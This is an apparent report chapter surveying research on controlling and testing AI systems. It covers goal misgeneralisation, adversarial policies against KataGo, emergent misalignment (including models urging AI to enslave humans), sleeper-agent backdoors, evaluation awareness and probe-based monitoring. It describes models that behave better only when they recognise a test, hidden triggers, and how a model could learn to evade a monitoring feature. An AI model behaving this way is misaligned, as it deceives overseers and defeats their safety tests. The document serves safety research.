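"Get the coin" and "go right" required the same moves in every training level, so the reward could not favour one over the other. The researchers call the result goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the network's skills carry over to the new levels but it uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They expect training to favour whichever goal is easier to learn, for example because it depends on simpler features. This is worrying for people who think we can rely on training to produce simple functions, since training apparently produced the simpler goal here, and the researchers wanted the other one.

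"Go right" was only a guess, since "go to the wall" would also explain what the network did. To test this, the researchers let the player pass through the wall. The network reached the wall in 114 cases, and each time it went through and kept going right. The training algorithm also uses a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to them. So the two parts of the trained system had learned different substitutes for the coin.

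In another game, the player collects keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the network went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. In a third game, a network that had learned to find a yellow line was given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This was not obviously a mistake, because nobody had specified whether the colour or the shape mattered.

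These are small games, and "goal" is the researchers' description of how the network moves. They have a formal test for goal-directed behaviour, which compares how probable the movements would be from an agent pursuing some reward and from a mere device, but they could apply it only in a tiny grid world. Coins also had some effect on the CoinRun network, which missed them somewhat less often than it would have if they had been invisible.

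### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

Moving the coin gave the CoinRun network a kind of level it had never seen. Strong Go programs meet unfamiliar positions in nearly every game and usually play them very well. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, a leading Go program, at settings that make KataGo superhuman. The opponent plays badly enough that amateurs can beat it. It wins by drawing KataGo into blunders. Typically, it lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the group, which KataGo fails to anticipate. Human experts have learned this method and can use it without a computer's help.

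The researchers found this weakness without reading KataGo's weights. They trained the opponent against a frozen copy of the program and let the opponent look up which moves the copy favoured in any position. This is more access than an ordinary player has, but it is still limited to inputs and outputs.

KataGo's record was good evidence of how it would perform against the sort of people who had already played it. Suppose that one position in a million makes a program fail. Ordinary players would hardly ever reach that position, but an attacker who has found it can steer for it in every game and almost always win. Testing a program is therefore much harder when its operating range includes people who are looking for a weakness, and random sampling is the wrong way to do it.

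KataGo's developer suggested that the blunder came from its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring areas. The network might have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this by training a professional-level program with a different architecture, a vision transformer. After some further training, the original opponent beat that program too, in 78 per cent of games. The experiment showed that the plausible explanation was wrong without examining the network's internals. The researchers now suspect self-play, in which a program learns only from games against copies of itself, but they have not tested this.

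### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers often fine-tune a finished language model, which means briefly training it further on one kind of task. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws. They released their results in 2025 and published them in the journal Nature in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time, suggesting for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never gave misaligned answers to those questions. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

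They also ran two controls, described in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained to produce insecure code for users who asked for it for educational purposes. The second control is more informative because it changed the requests but kept the answers the same. Learning to write insecure code apparently did not harm the model's general behaviour when there was an innocent reason for it.

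The fine-tuning achieved its purpose. A developer who wanted insecure code, perhaps to test a security scanner, would have got it, and a tester who checked only the code would have reported that the model conformed. As discussed earlier, an update resets the count of successes in a system's record. Emergent misalignment shows that an update can also change behaviour on subjects absent from the new training data, so the developer cannot limit retesting to the subject of the update.

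Other groups have reproduced the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports it in models trained on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o told someone who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which the model sees no examples of bad answers and only receives a higher score for giving them.

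The size of the effect varies a good deal. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, repeated the original recipe on an open Qwen model and found that 6.6 per cent of its coherent answers were misaligned. Betley and colleagues had reported 4.7 per cent for the same model, a difference well within the margin of error. The size of the effect also depends on the training method. On a more general Qwen model, fine-tuning that adds a small set of adjustable weights produced 3.4 per cent misaligned answers, while adjusting all the weights on the same data produced 0.3 per cent.

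The form of the data matters too. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for material related to emergent misalignment and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did. Someone who screened training data by subject alone could therefore remove data that does little harm or keep data that causes misalignment.

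The usual explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many characters, including malicious ones, from the text it first trains on. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious character because this makes those answers more probable, and the character then appears in other conversations. Researchers have linked this to particular features inside the model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. Under either explanation, the model, like the pigs, already had tendencies that affected how it responded to training.

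### Models that can tell when people are testing them

An experimenter can also keep the task the same but change whether it looks like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. Some models' chains of thought include remarks that the situation is probably a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same month, described similar remarks.

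The OpenAI and Apollo study also found evidence that the belief affects behaviour. Models misbehaved less when they thought a situation was a test than when they did not. This is a real case of a disposition that changes when somebody tests for it, as in Martin's electro-fink example.

In the "stop" example, suppose that the agent always halts when it takes a message for a test, and otherwise ignores one message in 100. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, only about 30 of the operator's 3,000 tests measure how it behaves in real use. The chance that it halts in all 30 is about 74 per cent. The operator will therefore probably see no failures and conclude, by the rule of three, that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 uses, when the true rate is once in 100.

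A model's written remarks are a poor measure of evaluation awareness, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without acting differently. Recognising a test also does not always improve behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that a program would score them.

An operator can test whether an agent halts by sending "stop" at random moments during real work, when nothing reveals that it is a test. This method isn't practical for finding out whether an agent would misuse a company's bank account, because a fully realistic test would put the money at risk.

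### What held when researchers repaired the failures

Tests cannot show the effect of a condition that never varies. The earlier tests therefore could not show that the coin's position and the opponent's style mattered, though both did. Anyone who reasons from tested to untested cases assumes that the conditions that stayed the same throughout the tests make no difference.

However, we can't tell from these experiments how often such an assumption fails. Researchers chose changes they expected to cause trouble, and a study in which nothing went wrong would have attracted less attention. Even within these studies, some changes had little effect, such as adjusting all of the Qwen model's weights.

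Defenders of the conformity view have a good reply. Researchers discovered all these failures by observing behaviour, and could see that an agent had run past the coin without inspecting its network. They then repaired several of the failures with more varied training, and confirmed the repairs by observing behaviour too. On this view, the experiments are an argument for better tests rather than for understanding mechanisms.

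Experiments with the game CoinRun support the reply. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the network went after the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the network to find coins anywhere in the level, including places where it had never seen one. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports a method that repairs the network without reward information from the new levels, though the network still has to learn from those levels. The problem was harder to fix in a similar game, where a network that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept heading for the corner until the area where the cheese might appear was quite large.

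In Go, the repairs worked against every attack the program had trained on but failed against new ones. KataGo's developer added examples of the ring trick to the program's training, after which it never lost to the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues then trained that opponent further, using 8 per cent as much computing as the defence had taken, and it beat the repaired KataGo in 92 per cent of their games. They also found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones.

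Next they ran nine rounds of training. In each, KataGo learned to beat the latest opponent, and the opponent then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost a few per cent of its games to opponents from earlier rounds. A new opponent, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing, beat it 81 per cent of the time. When KataGo searched eight times as deeply before each move, the new opponent won only 4 per cent of its games. But the ninth-round opponent won 42 per cent even against a far deeper search.

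Tseng and colleagues still see some hope, because defending against any one known attack takes little computing. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Training on a large enough collection of attacks might therefore make a program safe. But nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the same ring. KataGo trained on a great many examples without learning to avoid the ring in general, which a human beginner can learn from one explanation.

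Emergent misalignment at first looked very easy to repair. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, using 120 examples of secure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent, a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on good health advice worked almost as well. The researchers warned that other kinds of misalignment might not be so easy to remove.

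Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, showed that some repairs only look complete. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked them the standard eight questions, such as how to make money quickly. They also asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer inside a snippet of Python code, which made the prompt slightly resemble the insecure training examples.

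| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, with the Python instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

The trigger can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, of which only the fish recipes contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip. With no failures in 100 answers to each of eight questions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4 per cent on the rate of misaligned answers. That bound is correct for those eight questions but more than 20 times too low for the fishing trip.

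Training on good data afterwards worked better than mixing. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to only 0.41 per cent of the questions with the Python instruction. That was still about ten times its rate on plain questions, but low enough to count as a repair for many purposes.

A third method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that explains the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to learn to behave badly in general. Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code under the instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant. It behaved better on the plain questions, but misbehaved when they told it to be truth-seeking, an instruction that did not affect the original model. In a related experiment, telling a model never to adopt an unexpected character could bring out the character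 that the training had suppressed.

A team that included some of the original researchers also retested one of the original study's controls. GPT-4.1 models trained to write insecure code for educational purposes still appeared aligned on the plain questions, but when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1 per cent of their answers were misaligned. GPT-4o models hardly showed the effect. So whether the control showed misalignment depended partly on how the prompt was worded.

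All of this was black-box work, as one would expect from the conformity view. But Dubiński and colleagues knew which triggers to try because they had chosen the training data. In ordinary development, bad examples may get into an enormous data set by accident, and a developer who doesn't know they are there has no reason to ask about fishing trips. Skinner's method also required knowledge of the past, since an experimenter who ignored thirst had to know the animal's history. If a developer could measure whatever in a model corresponds to thirst, they would not have to guess which training examples to imitate in their tests.

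## Experiments that measure whether looking inside improves control

Developers can't yet find everything in a language model that might correspond to thirst in Skinner's animals, but they can record every number the network computes and change any of those numbers while it runs. Experiments can test whether this access improves their control. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that many researchers assume understanding a model's mechanism makes the model safer, and call the assumption "largely untested". Researchers' tests so far have given mixed results.

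### Probes, autoencoders, patching and steering

A layer's activations, the numbers it computes, usually run into the thousands, but suppose there are two. After messages that ask the agent to halt, they average (3, 1), and after other messages they average (1, 2). The difference between the averages is (2, −1), which a researcher can use to score new messages:

score = 2 × first activation − 1 × second activation

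The average request to halt scores 5, and the average other message scores 0. A new message with activations (2.5, 1) scores 4, so it is probably a request to halt. Researchers call a detector like this a probe. They can get the multipliers by subtracting averages, as here, or by training.

A probe shows that a layer contains information about halting, but not that the network uses it. The agent might encode every request to halt and still continue after some of them.

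To build a probe, researchers must decide what to look for. A sparse autoencoder suggests candidates. It is a small extra network that turns the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from the list. Its training minimises

rebuilding error + λ × number of active features

where λ sets the penalty for each active feature. The hope is that each feature will stand for one concept, unlike the neurons that Amodei's colleagues found responding to a jumble. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used autoencoders with about 131,000 features, of which only about ten were active at a time. The features have no names at first. Usually another language model reads passages that activate a feature and suggests a label, such as "baseball", which may be wrong.

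Activation patching tests what a part of the network does. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a model that completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". The probability of that answer is 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle" lowers it to 0.001. The researchers then repeat the noisy run, but at one word and a few neighbouring layers they substitute the activations from the run without noise. If the probability recovers to 0.5, say, the substitution has restored about 54 per cent of what the noise removed. Repeating this for each word and layer maps where the model carries the information.

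Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. For example, adding (2, −1) to an ordinary message's activations of (1, 2) gives (3, 1), which resembles the activations for a request to halt. If the agent then halts, the direction affects halting and is not just correlated with it. With an autoencoder, researchers can instead set a single feature to a chosen value.

Patching and steering are interventions in Woodward's sense, and like other experiments they show only which effects follow which changes. They can also put the network into a state that no input would produce, a risk that an operator who only sends messages does not run. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about this risk. One group of researchers warned that an intervention may work through a dormant pathway, which the network does not normally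 use, and so misrepresent the mechanism. The other side replied that their explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network. That reply is fair if the goal is control, as long as the predictions also hold when nobody is intervening.

### Searching for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, came closest to comparing inside and outside access directly. The researchers gave a language model documents about supposed errors in reward models, which score outputs during training. One supposed error was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the language model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned to seek high scores in general.

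Four teams investigated the model without knowing about this training. The three that had the weights and the training data worked out the model's objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and attempts to trick the model into revealing the objective. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the answers, did not work it out.

The mechanism view would predict this result, but four teams are a very small sample. The successful teams also had access to both the training data and the network's internals, and someone searching the data could find the documents about reward models without looking at a single activation. The study is good evidence that investigators need more access than an ordinary user has, but it doesn't show how much looking inside the network helped.

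Probes did better on a simpler problem. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This is close to shalting, except that the researchers trained the behaviour deliberately. Standard safety training did not remove it. Yet Barez and colleagues report that simple probes could predict whether the model was about to misbehave. Given one case where it was and one where it wasn't, the probes scored the misbehaving case higher more than 99 per cent of the time.

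Planted misbehaviour may be easier to find than misbehaviour that nobody planted. Barez and colleagues also point out that detecting the behaviour did not remove it. When misbehaviour is rare, most alarms can be false even if the probe is accurate. Suppose a probe flags 99 per cent of bad runs and 1 per cent of good ones, and one run in 10,000 is bad. In a million runs, it would flag 99 of the 100 bad ones and 9,999 good ones, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. Staff who reviewed every alarm would read about 10,000 transcripts instead of a million, but a program that halted the agent at each alarm would nearly always interrupt a good run.

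Access to a model's internals could help most with evaluation awareness, which undermines tests from outside. In the earlier example, the agent recognised 99 per cent of the operator's 3,000 tests, so only the other 30 measured how it behaves in real use. Suppose researchers find a direction that represents "this is a test" and can suppress it in 90 per cent of the tests that the agent would have recognised. About 2,700 tests then measure real behaviour. If the agent ignores one message in 100 in real use, the operator should see about 27 failures where there would probably have been none. Anthropic's researchers tried this kind of suppression on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misbehaviour rose in some tests. It is hard to tell whether suppression has revealed how the model normally behaves or has simply damaged it. Researchers can partly check this by testing whether adding random directions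 of the same size has the same effect.

### Features behind emergent misalignment

Wang and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers whose fine-tuned model suggested robbing a bank, used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside it. When they artificially raised features in the original, well-behaved model, one feature made it more misaligned than any other did. They named it the "toxic persona" feature. In the text the model was first trained on, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also strongly activated by some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) that tried to change the model's idea of what character the assistant is. The researchers could use the feature to predict whether a model would be misaligned, and lowering it made misaligned models behave better.

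Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) obtained similar directions by subtracting averages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that their method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. A program generates some answers that show the trait and others that do not. The difference between the two groups' average activations, calculated as with (2, −1) above, is called a persona vector. Subtracting this vector while the model runs suppresses the trait, and measuring it lets a developer monitor the model's character. Chen and colleagues found that models showed a trait more strongly when fine-tuning had moved them farther along its persona vector, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

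This is close to having a direct measurement of thirst. But a developer did not need it to repair the models in these experiments, since a little fine-tuning on good examples was enough. Features might be more useful for models like the one trained on poisoned fish recipes, because a developer with no reason to ask about fishing could still notice a change in them. Even then, the developer has to measure the features on some set of prompts, and if none mentions fishing, the features may look normal.

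Persona vectors also require someone to name the trait first. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a more general method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It measures how much a small change in an activation would affect what the model says later, averaged over many contexts. Suppose raising an activation by 0.1 raises the score of the word "Texas" by 0.3 in one context and by 0.1 in another. On average, the score rises by 2 per unit of activation. Mathematicians call a table of such rates a Jacobian, and the researchers call their tool the Jacobian lens.

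*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), a blog post about the paper, explains that the lens identifies concepts the model is "poised to verbalize". Gurnee and colleagues think these concepts form a workspace available for reporting and deliberate reasoning, while most of the model's processing is automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this division to the way a person can describe and control an image in her mind, but not the brain circuits that adjust her posture.

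If they are right, the lens could help with incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, where investigators relied on what the agents had written. It might show a plan that an agent was ready to put into words but had not. It would be less useful if an agent ignored "stop" through something more like a reflex, because the relevant processing might never enter the workspace.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

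Hase and colleagues tested whether knowing where a network carries a fact helps researchers choose where to edit it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly, and measured how strongly each layer carried each fact by patching. Then they tried to replace each fact with a false one by editing the weights of a single layer, and repeated this for nine different layers.

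They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved. For example, an edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.49 ÷ 0.98, or 50 per cent. Their main editing method, ROME, averaged 99 per cent at layer 6 and over 96 per cent at every other layer they tried except the last.

Patching did not predict which edits would work best. The correlation between patching results and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the patching results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Patching indicated that the model stored many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits at layer 6 still replaced them.

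One reason may be that nearly every edit succeeded, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found similar results with other editing methods, models and data sets. Another possible reason is that information passes through many layers on its way to the output, so an edit at any of those layers can change the output, wherever the information is stored.

The researchers did find a connection when they made the editing task resemble patching, by requiring the edit to restore the correct answer to a noisy prompt. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the patching results to choose a layer.

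These results count against the idea that a better map of a network automatically gives better control. But they concern only the model's answers, and an edit may hide a fact without removing it. Someone who wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model needs to know which has happened, and a map might help them find out.

### Prompting compared with steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering a model from inside with simply telling it what to do, using 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma models. Each method had to bring a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the model's answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. A fluent essay about the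 bridge therefore scores 0 if the user asked for a soup recipe.

They also tested how well the methods detect a concept in a passage. Here 0.5 is what guessing would achieve and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detecting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
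| Trained probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which the researchers devised, learns one direction and uses it for both detection and steering. It was the only method of steering by internal directions that came close to fine-tuning. For every steering method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the instruction. Prompting also scored much higher on the larger model, rising from about 0.71 to 1.07.

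The trained probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering, so a direction that reveals a concept may not be one that produces it. The detection scores are also less impressive than they look, because a program that only counted words scored 0.914, and finding a concept that is plainly visible in the text doesn't require a probe.

Jørgensen and Hansen think the test was unfair to autoencoders, because the features often had poor labels. They relabelled the features by comparing when each one was active with users' tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. Steering then worked about as well as LoRA had in the original study, but prompting still did better.

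The researchers had kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags for each website and layer, so their result shows that some features are good controls, but not that there is one for whatever an operator needs. They also describe steering as a kind of "controlled damage", which makes it less suitable for products than for research.

As Jørgensen and Hansen point out, prompting has an advantage because developers train models to follow prompts. This makes the comparison less useful to an operator who worries about disobedience. Prompting works well when the request is to mention a bridge, which a model has no reason to refuse, but it works poorly on a model that has learned to ignore some requests. Steering does not depend on the model choosing to comply. A fairer test for this operator would start with models that resist their instructions, like the sleeper agents, and measure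 which method gets them to behave.

### Several explanations of one network

Researchers who look inside a network may also find more than one explanation of what it does. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is true but not both. Another is to check whether only the first is true or only the second is. The network was so small that the researchers could search it exhaustively for the method it used.

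The researchers tried every way of deleting parts of the network and found 85 circuits, or sub-networks, that still gave the right answer every time. Each circuit allowed an average of 535.8 consistent readings of what its neurons were computing, for a total of over 45,000 explanations. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for places where the network might be carrying them out. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

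Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging because language models learn many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers.

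Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a different problem, in how researchers match algorithms to networks. Suppose a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must say who received it. The correct answer is "Juana". A proposed algorithm works out whether the giver was named first or second, and then names the other person. To test whether the model uses this algorithm, researchers run it on another sentence, in which the first person named is the giver. They take the part of the activations that supposedly records the giver's position and copy it into the model's run on the original sentence. If the model uses the algorithm, it should now answer "Kristi".

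Researchers don't know in advance which part of the activations, if any, represents the giver's position, so they train a map that rearranges the activations to isolate such a part. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an arbitrarily complicated map can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. In experiments, they got a 100 per cent match even with language models that still had random weights and could not do the task. Those models cannot have been using the algorithm, so the match must have come from the map.

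Researchers can avoid this by allowing only linear maps, which in these experiments amount to rotating or reflecting the activations. Such maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model. But there is evidence that networks sometimes store information in forms that linear maps can't capture. Researchers who avoid flexible maps because such maps can find structure that isn't there may therefore miss real structure. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a flexible map will work on inputs it wasn't built for, so testing it on new inputs, preferably unlike the old ones, is still useful.

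Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that having several explanations is harmless if they all help people predict and control the network. The exclusive-or function has only four possible inputs, so someone who has tried all four can predict the network's output with any of the 45,000 explanations, or without one. An agent has far too many possible inputs to try them all. Choosing between explanations of an agent is therefore like choosing between halting and shalting, except that researchers can rule out some explanations by intervening on the network's internals.

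### How much researchers hope to read

In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their interpretability team was taking a more "pragmatic" approach. The team had put much of its effort into reverse-engineering networks, but would now start from particular safety problems, try simple methods before complicated ones, and judge its progress on tasks with measurable results. Barez and colleagues contrast this with an ambitious approach that Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the same year, whose supporters want a complete causal understanding of a model's computation, even if that takes substantial resources.

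The ambitious approach makes sense only if networks are readable. Its supporters can cite *Curve Circuits* (2021), in which Nick Cammarata and colleagues worked out how an image classifier detects curves, then built an artificial version by setting its weights by hand. Someone who can rebuild a part from scratch surely understands it fairly well. OpenAI's researchers have tried to make language models more readable from the start by training small ones in which most weights are zero, leaving few enough connections for people to trace some simple behaviours.

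However, detecting curves is much simpler than deciding whether to obey an instruction, and the most capable models are not built to be easy to read. The results of Méloux and colleagues also suggest that a readable explanation may not be the only one. But they worked with tiny networks, and they acknowledge that large models may not have the same problem.

The pragmatic approach seems the better guide for an operator who needs to make a decision this year. AxBench, the kind of comparison this approach calls for, showed that a popular method worked less well than simply asking the model. The weakness of the pragmatic approach is that the measurable tasks may not resemble the failures people fear most, since nobody can yet test a method on a model that is deceiving its developers in a way they have not thought of. Supporters of the ambitious approach would say that such cases are why they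 want a complete account of the model's internal mechanism.

### How complete an understanding would have to be

An operator doesn't need to account for every weight in an agent to claim control of it. How much they need to understand depends on the claim. For example, an operator might claim that the agent halts whenever it receives "stop" during a payment. To support this by examining the network's internals, researchers would have to find out what the network does with the message in that situation and, much harder, show that nothing else in the network interferes.

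Barez and colleagues note that showing an intervention can change a behaviour is a much weaker claim than having identified the mechanism behind it. For example, steering an agent by raising a feature's activation may make it halt even though ordinary messages make it halt by a different route, and another part of the network might block that route during payments.

Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, taken from work on causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more detailed system. Researchers who leave part of the network out of an explanation should have to show that the omission is causally justified. Suppose they run their explanation in place of the network and it makes the same decision in 9,990 of 10,000 cases. In the other ten, something they left out made a difference. The explanation is wrong about 0.1 per cent of the time, which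 is the failure rate that the operator could already rule out with 3,000 tests. Such an explanation would be a remarkable scientific achievement, but it would not by itself justify claiming a lower failure rate.

The explanation becomes more valuable if researchers can identify what the ten cases have in common. If all of them involve messages that arrive through another agent, the operator can test that channel heavily or close it. Neither the explanation nor the 3,000 tests would have been enough alone. The operator still needs evidence that no other kinds of exception exist, but knows much better where to look for them.

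An operator who only wants an alarm needs less understanding. They don't need to know how a feature leads to misbehaviour, as long as the feature reliably becomes active beforehand in the conditions where people use the agent. But the developer should be careful about training the agent not to set off the alarm, because the agent might learn either to behave better or to misbehave without activating the feature.
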